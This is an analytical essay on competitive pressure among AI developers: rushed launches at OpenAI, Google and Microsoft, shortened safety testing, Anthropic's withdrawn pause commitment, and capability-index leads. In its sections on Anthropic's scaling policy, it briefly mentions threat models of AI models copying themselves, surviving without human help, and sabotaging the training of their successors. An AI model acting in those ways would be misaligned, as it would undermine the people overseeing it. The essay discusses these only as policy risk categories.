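It may not even have stopped rivals from rushing. According to four unnamed people in the Reuters report, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to produce one as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Members of the team have confirmed on the record that some colleagues wanted to wait, and an anniversary article on TechYes (2024) names two of them, Kim and Fedus. That makes it credible that OpenAI had a choice about timing. The claim about Anthropic comes from the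 four unnamed people, whose account was published while the two companies were competing to sell shares to the public.

If the rumour of a chatbot that Anthropic had built but not released was enough to hurry a rival, Anthropic's restraint failed partly because it covered only the release. News of a close competitor has a similar effect in the model of Armstrong and his colleagues. A developer that hopes to avoid provoking others therefore has to consider what it trains as well as what it releases.

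### Google changes its standards

Google had been more cautious than OpenAI. In 2020 it announced Meena, a chatbot similar to its later Bard, but decided it was too risky to release, according to three people cited in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* (April 2023), a New York Times report carried by Communications Today. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, describes what followed, using internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers.

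Google scores its products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for the public. At a meeting that December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the staff responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that a product might need only 80% or 85% on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%. Products still had to score 100% on child safety. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told research and safety executives to speed up AI projects. In a recording that the New York Times reviewed, Gennai summed up his message to them as "Let's get in line".

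In February 2023, a Google employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message. The next month, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process said that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Gennai disputes much of this. She said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, and that she had corrected mistakes in the document and added further risks. A group of senior leaders then made the decision. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debate. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. In Fox Business' *Former Google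 employee*, an anonymous former employee rejected Gennai's later defence that demonstrations did not normally go through the usual review.

Google tested Bard and its reviewers did their work, but the company became willing to release products with worse results than it would have accepted before. Counting weeks of testing would not reveal this kind of carelessness.

The evidence that a rival caused the change is also unusually good. Google held back Meena for more than two years but released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT. Bard may have been a better product, which would explain some of the difference, but the recording and the account of the December meeting suggest that ChatGPT was also a cause. Many witnesses are unnamed, though Gennai confirms that she changed the reviewers' document and disputes only how and why.

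Google had been cautious but became less so in response to OpenAI's release. Players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also tended to play Unsafe after a competitor did.

### Microsoft's head start

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "The race starts today," according to *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023). Months earlier, ethicists and other employees had warned that such a chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Five current and former employees told the New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its guidelines on responsible AI. Three people said that ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used.

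Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, answered that key people did have access to the training data, that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. She said six years of work on AI ethics had let the company "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Microsoft also limited the first release and added filters against harmful content.

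Microsoft was already trying to get ahead before ChatGPT came out, although people often cite Bing as a reaction to it. Employees wrote their warnings around May 2022. That summer, Nadella decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups. ChatGPT was also the product of Microsoft's own partner, though its success may have added to the hurry.

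Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, justified the company's speed in an email in March 2023. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems that Microsoft could solve later, because the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. The email came after the Bing launch, so it is evidence of the mood at Microsoft and not of why the company launched when it did. That month Microsoft laid off the rest of the ethics team, though Crampton said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Schillace's reasoning resembles the leadership claim but does not mention safety. A company that only wants to win has the same reasons to hurry as one that believes it must win for everybody's sake, and their behaviour would look the same to outsiders.

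### OpenAI's shrinking tests

The clearest evidence of less testing time concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, which calls for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. Three unnamed people told the Washington Post that safety staff felt pressure to rush these tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

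An OpenAI representative from the testing team, also unnamed, confirmed that the evaluations took a single week. The representative said this was enough time to finish them, though the timing was "squeezed". To prepare, the team had held dry runs in the weeks before, lined up human testers in several cities, and warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

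OpenAI rushed the tests, but it had a plan in case the model failed, and even the employees who complained had expected it to pass. Those employees blamed the launch date and did not say that a rival's plans had set it. The episode is strong evidence that a commercial deadline can shorten testing, but weaker evidence that competition does.

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned days after the launch and wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, finds such departures telling because people who worried about AI had few better places to work on the problem.

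But it is unclear from Leike's words whether OpenAI neglected safety to keep up with rivals or to make money from its products. Salib favours the second explanation, but only the first would bear on the leadership claim. Another safety researcher who left OpenAI did blame competition. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes the researcher's view that even a responsible developer faces others who cut corners to catch up, which "pushes all to speed up".

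Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. A current tester called this reckless. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster and that it tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness (quoted on Goldbach's blog, 2025).

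OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, and much of that period fell in the same winter in which it rushed out ChatGPT. Competition evidently did not make the company hurry every release. Testing time later fell sharply, but time is a poor measure of how much testing a company does. An automated test can do in an hour what once took people weeks, and a modest update may need less checking than a new generation of model.

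More specific complaints are more persuasive. OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, and then developed the model further before releasing it. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Another complaint was about fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further on a dangerous subject to find out how much harm it could do if misused. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini described such a result for the older GPT-4o but gave none for its newer models, an omission that faster software would not explain.

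### Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limits and safety tests. At the White House in July 2023, Google had pledged to publish such reports for every major release that advanced the state of the art, and it had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated it.

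Google published an eight-page model card 22 days after the release and a fuller report on 28 April, according to Howays, a website that summarised TIME's coverage. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They wrote in an open letter that the release "sets a dangerous precedent", according to TIME. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and outside testing companies, though this protects users from a bad launch only if it happens beforehand.

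Anyone could see that the report was missing, so this case doesn't rely on unnamed sources. But it shows only that Google documented the model late, and Google may have tested it as thoroughly as it said. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, attributed the delay to a "competitive rush to dominate the field", which is a reasonable guess from outside the company. OpenAI took even longer to document GPT-4o. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

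Late safety reports also weaken a company's argument that it should keep its lead because its rivals are less careful. To judge that argument, the public has to compare safety practices, and nobody can do so at launch if the reports come weeks or months later.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Reporters look for launches that upset somebody, so the well-known episodes will make haste seem more common than it is. A fair test would record when the final version of every major release was ready and how long testing lasted, then compare releases that closely followed a rival's launch with the rest. It would also have to count models that developers delayed or never released, as some did in 2026.

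### Whether training became faster

These episodes are much weaker evidence about the speed of training. Enormous models followed ChatGPT, but the growth started long before. Anthropic noted in its 2023 statement that the computing power used for the largest models was already growing about tenfold a year in the mid-2010s. Showing that the race sped up training would require evidence that models improved faster after 2022 than that earlier trend implied, and that other causes don't explain the difference.

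A release most plausibly speeds up other developers' work by attracting investment to the industry. ChatGPT's success brought a rush of investment, and developers spend much of what they raise on computing power. A release can therefore speed up training at other companies a year or two later, even if the released model is harmless. This would make early release more serious than it looks, but the launches alone don't show how large the effect was.

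The evidence that rivals influence what a developer trains is somewhat better. Three unnamed people told Reuters that in late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic's success with Claude Code. Moving researchers between projects can speed up one capability without speeding up the whole field, though when every developer copies the most successful approach, that approach probably advances faster.

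Leike wrote in his resignation statement that his team had been "struggling for compute", meaning computing power, and found it increasingly hard to do its research. That fits Gan's model, in which competition draws computing power into capability research. Leike did not say how much his team lacked or what OpenAI used the computing power for instead. If OpenAI used it to serve ChatGPT's customers, his team's loss did not speed up training.

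## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, a decision it could have reversed at any time. In September 2023 it publicly promised to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards weren't ready. It never paused under that promise, and withdrew it in February 2026, giving competition as its main reason.

### The race to the top

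In November 2026, Amodei set out the argument on which he and his colleagues founded Anthropic. He wrote that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how developers build the technology, although people often talk as if the probability were fixed. He argued that a careful company could therefore make its rivals' models safer as well as its own. Rivals could adopt its published safety methods, and its analyses of risk would help the public oversee the industry. Its responsible practices would also attract talented people, so rivals would have to match those practices to compete for staff.

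Amodei describes the effect on hiring in most detail. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He calls the whole process a "race to the top" and stresses that it does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

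Amodei also admits to "a real tension": a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, but it also speeds up the whole field. A delay that lost Anthropic first place would therefore reduce its influence, but would also ease some of the pressure on other companies to move faster. The argument for staying in front depends on which effect is larger, and Amodei does not estimate either.

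The best evidence that the race to the top works is the spread of safety frameworks. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted one after Anthropic published the first. But a framework takes fairly little effort to write. It is less clear that good publicity and a few recruits would persuade a rival to copy a more demanding measure, such as a long pause, when it could get ahead by not doing so.

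### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined a series of AI safety levels, or ASLs, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The levels were modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic described a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model.

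- ASL-1 covered models that plainly posed no such risk, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time.
- ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.
- Anthropic left ASL-4 for later but promised to define its tests before training any ASL-3 model.

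Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, meant to prevent a model's theft or escape, had to be in place before Anthropic trained or stored it, and deployment measures before anyone used it. For ASL-3, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the model's weights (its trained parameters), and it would not deploy the model until thorough expert testing had found no risk of catastrophe.

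The promise to pause followed from this scheme. Anthropic would stop scaling up its models or delay releasing them "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the next level. Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

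In the original policy, Anthropic also said it would measure risk against a world without other advanced AI, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". About two and a half years later, its case for withdrawing the promise rested largely on the opposite view, that its duties depend on what rivals do.

Anthropic moved towards that view in stages. According to GovAI, its first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, of October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge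 the overall risk and press the US government to act.

The promise changed what Anthropic did by serving as a deadline when the company was able to meet it. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its newest model was safe without them. These include classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later revision, believes Anthropic's models would be easier to misuse if the policy had not made many departments cooperate on work they would otherwise have put off. He is unsure whether that protection was worth all the effort.

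### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the single list of required safeguards with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second contains what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but it says it "cannot commit to following" these measures alone.

| Ability of the AI | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
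|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
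| Could sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument covering states, thieves, the company's own staff (including its chief executive) and the AI itself |

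The two lists differ little in the first row, and Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations there and in the third. They differ most in the last row, where Anthropic plans a good deal of useful work but does not promise that it will be enough. The old policy had required enough protection, whatever that took. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic did give up its promise of stronger ones later.

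Anthropic also introduced two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals meant to be ambitious but achievable, such as finding new ways to protect its models from the best-equipped attackers. The company calls these "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". It will grade its own progress and try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to reach them.

In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world, and it defends continuing partly by pointing to the risk that other developers create anyway, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how that comparison affected its decision. In that case, it must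 also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

In effect, Anthropic has to state the leadership claim in writing and support it, which is more than other developers have offered when they cite their rivals. This requirement covers two of the conditions in the first section, that the rival is less careful and that being ahead reduces risk, but it doesn't make Anthropic show that no milder step would work. Version 3.0 required external review of such a report only if it covered a "highly capable" model and the public version left out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk for themselves.

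### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's remaining commitments about competitors. All three depend on evidence about other companies.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
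| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay its own highly capable models as needed until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

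Anthropic does not promise a delay, however dangerous its own model is, when a competitor is close behind and nobody can tell whether the competitor's safeguards are adequate, which is the case that worries people most. It also does not promise to delay a dangerous model that falls short of "highly capable". An AI that helped experts develop new biological weapons, for instance, might fall short because it did little to speed up research.

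Anthropic never says how long a "significant lead" is, in months or on any measure of capability. A delay uses up the lead, so the definition determines how long the promise lasts. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and its rival keeps working at the same pace. The promise would lapse after five months of delay if a significant lead means more than three months, and after two if it means more than six. The standard of proof also changes. The duty to delay begins only with clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant.

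Anthropic employees judge this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, approve the Risk Reports and decide whether development goes ahead. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including the word "significant". If the argument about other developers' risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust.

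Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, it added that nothing in Appendix A prevents it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This wording allows such a pause but does not require one. Anthropic has voluntarily postponed at least one training run, in November. Another revision let the Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete reports to all regular staff. At least 200 employees now see them, and the rest get a version with small omissions.

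The most important revisions changed the definition of "highly capable", since the first two commitments depend on it. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this test with two alternatives: either the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. In July, Anthropic made the second test harder to meet by requiring that progress also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research.

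Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier rate without AI, but AI brings it back to the earlier rate. Progress is then twice what it would otherwise be, which could have met the April test. To meet the July test, it would have to double again, to four times what people could manage without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the policy is meant to catch runaway acceleration, not steady progress. That definition is sensible, but it means AI could be doing half the work of advancing the frontier before Anthropic had any duty to delay under the second test.

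### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the argument about rivals in its simplest form. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him as saying that the company felt stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He was describing a situation where others continue regardless and Anthropic adds no risk of its own, which is hard to reconcile with being at the frontier. OpenAI reportedly rushed out ChatGPT because of a rumour about an unreleased Claude. Anthropic was behind at the time, and a developer in the lead puts more pressure on its rivals.

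The argument about rivals also doesn't explain why Anthropic needed a new policy. Under the 2024 clause, it could already lower its safeguards if a careless competitor was about to pass a danger threshold. The new policy makes a difference when Anthropic reaches the threshold first, with rivals some months behind. The old promise would have required it to stop at that point, but the new policy requires this only if Anthropic's lead is clear.

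Anthropic wanted this freedom partly because it did not expect to meet its own standards. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders thought its models might well have the relevant abilities within two years. He saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

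The best reason for the change is that a lead of a few months can't cover a pause of several years, so Anthropic would almost certainly have lost its place at the frontier if it had kept its promise. But this reason applies only to a long pause. Anthropic could have promised a delay of, say, three months at each threshold and a public account of which safeguards were missing. Karnofsky answers that he had very little confidence that anyone could write down in advance when a pause would be wise.

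He also thought that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If declaring a model dangerous would have forced the company to stop, its staff had a strong reason to conclude that it wasn't. Risk Reports can be more candid now that a bad finding no longer triggers a pause. This argument has some merit, but it is easy for a company to be honest about breaking a rule when breaking it has no consequences. A company could also reduce the temptation by letting outsiders judge whether its models are dangerous.

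There was also no clear point at which models became dangerous. When Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy, it hoped that once a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

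Karnofsky therefore expected that a company that stopped alone to raise the alarm would look deluded, encourage its rivals and probably help them raise money and recruit. He thought some companies close behind would see its pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He also thought a developer that seems likely to win is in a better position to propose a draw. He did not rule out a unilateral pause in the future, and wrote that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

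Part of this forecast was soon out of date. Seven months after Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation, Amodei was calling for common limits, and employees across the industry soon supported them. The security failures of that summer may have changed more minds than any company's pause would have in February. Still, by September Anthropic might have found it useful to offer its rivals the promise it had dropped as politically hopeless.

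### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, raised the main objection with Anthropic's staff. He wrote that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it "when the environment is not favourable". Anthropic had promised restraint in case safety and speed came into conflict. If the promise lapses whenever rivals are close, it binds the company mainly when the company has little to lose by keeping it.

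Others had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When a critic complained online that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from the impression that the policy was binding, because people decided whether to work for the company or support it partly on that basis. He adds that many of them had earlier believed, also after talking to staff, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

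Anthropic's defenders answer that the policy never ruled out changes. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He was surprised by how few people could say exactly who had promised them what. Hubinger says he was explaining what the policy's limits were and never claimed that they could not change. Karnofsky also denies that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, since he first pushed for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

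These replies show that Anthropic did not break the letter of its policy, but they don't explain why so many careful readers misjudged it. Anthropic had told the British government that the pause was the policy's most notable feature, and in May 2025 it was still describing the whole policy as a public commitment. The exceptions came much further down in the text, and GovAI found the one about competitors in a footnote. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, concedes that the company's text and many of its staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound far firmer than they were, which he calls "pretty poor judgement".

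Several of Anthropic's critics think it should not have kept the promise. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable given what Anthropic was trying to do, and that the company was right to abandon it. He still wants people to hold the company to account, because otherwise such promises would have no force. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change early instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. But he expects "you should see the other guy" to become an excuse for almost any risk, and thinks Anthropic should now say "intends" instead of "committed". He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever takes a long and costly pause.

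Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise that Anthropic would not have honoured, and they valued the new reports. But they also thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a report in which Anthropic admits the danger and justifies the release will attract much less attention than a pause, which would have been a credible sign of danger. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before deploying the most capable models.

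One reader of Karnofsky's post objected to the idea that a cautious developer must not fall behind an incautious one. The reader argued that caution describes what a company does, so a company that abandons its restraints to keep up with a reckless rival is no longer the cautious one. This goes too far if the company still has better safeguards than a rival moving at the same speed, as Anthropic expects to. But each safeguard a developer gives up to stay ahead slightly weakens the case for wanting it to lead, because that case depends on the developer being more cautious than its rival.

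### How competitor clauses can release each other

Other developers' safeguards also depend on their rivals. OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant company adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

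Each clause looks reasonable for one company, but problems arise when two companies have them. Suppose A and B both protect their models at level 10 on some scale, and each may drop to the other's level if the other is less careful. A wrongly concludes that B is about to release a model at level 6. The table shows what happens if each company then lowers its protection as far as its clause allows, and compares this with a clause like OpenAI's, under which a company must stay at least one level above its rival, up to level 10.

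| Step | Each may match the other | Each must stay above the other |
|---|---|---|
| A misjudges B | A 6, B 10 | A 7, B 10 |
| B responds to A | A 6, B 6 | A 7, B 8 |
| A responds to B | A 6, B 6 | A 9, B 8 |
| B responds to A | A 6, B 6 | A 9, B 10 |
| A responds to B | A 6, B 6 | A 10, B 10 |

With matching clauses, A's mistaken belief becomes true. Both companies end up at level 6, and each can truthfully cite the other's level as its justification without having broken its policy. With the stricter clause, both return to level 10, because staying at any lower level would require each company to be more careful than the other, which is impossible. This recovery depends on each company seeing the other's real safeguards. If both underestimate their rival's safeguards, both can stay at a low level while sincerely believing that they are the more careful one.

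Under Anthropic's old policy, the company began with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. Under Appendix A of the new policy, as GovAI observes, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Suppose A and B have both adopted Appendix A and neither has a lead. The first commitment then binds neither of them. Each would have to delay and match the other if the other could show that it had contained the danger, but neither can show this yet. Both therefore continue, even if neither makes a mistake.

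Karnofsky regards Anthropic's clauses as a signal of its intentions and doesn't expect them to solve this problem. They could help if one company found a way to contain the danger and let its competitors check it, since the others would then have to catch up on safety before going further. Until then, the firmest protection comes from commitments that don't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic has kept one such commitment, its promise to maintain at least its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons even if rivals are careless.

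## How large the leads are, and the claim about China

Every version of the leadership claim assumes that a developer has a lead it could lose. Outsiders can't see how far each company's research has progressed, so they compare released models. One of the broadest comparisons is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score.

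### How the index works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. Epoch therefore estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time, from all the results together. A model's expected result on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

expected result = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (*C* − *D*))),

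where *C* is the model's capability score, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Take an invented benchmark with *D* = 150 and *k* = 0.2. A model that scores 145 on the index would get 27% of it right, and one that scores 155 would get 73%. But models at 170 and 175 would get 98.2% and 99.3%, so the benchmark would barely tell them apart.

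Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, one point represents about 26 days of progress at the frontier.

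### Weeks between American developers

GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026. Since then, the median leader has lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Those figures are for individual models, and a company often overtakes its own model with a newer one. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI held first place from April 2025, when it released o3, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it that November. OpenAI regained first place in December and still held it in June 2026. A developer can therefore stay ahead much longer than seven weeks, though often by very little. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference equal to about a week of progress, while Epoch's margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 158 to 170. *Updating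 the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry 2026) describes a newer method that gives better-founded margins of error and compares models directly.

The autumn of 2026 was just as close. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Two points are worth about seven weeks. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Fable 5.1. (Epoch recalculates old scores as new results arrive, which probably explains why Fable had gained two points.)

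In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for first place, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The best score on Epoch's index has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, which does not name the top model. The model Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 147 models in November 2025 and now ranks 55th of 240.

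A single American company that delays by six or seven weeks can therefore easily lose first place. But the company that overtakes it will probably be one of two or three other American developers, and may not stay ahead for long. The original leader has to compare its own carefulness with that of these developers.

### Months between American and Chinese models

Chinese models trail by more. One measure of a model's lag is how long ago the world's best model scored about the same. The table gives this figure for four Chinese models from the spring of 2026, using Epoch's scores.

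| Chinese model | Released | Score | Earlier leader with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | Between GPT-5 Pro (150.5) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 5 to 6½ months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 24 April 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 8½ months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 7 months |

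Qwen3.7-Max was also about eight points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader at the time. At 14 points a year, that gap is about seven months, so the two ways of measuring roughly agree. If a five-point gain still corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a model eight points behind can handle tasks about a third as long as those the leader can handle.

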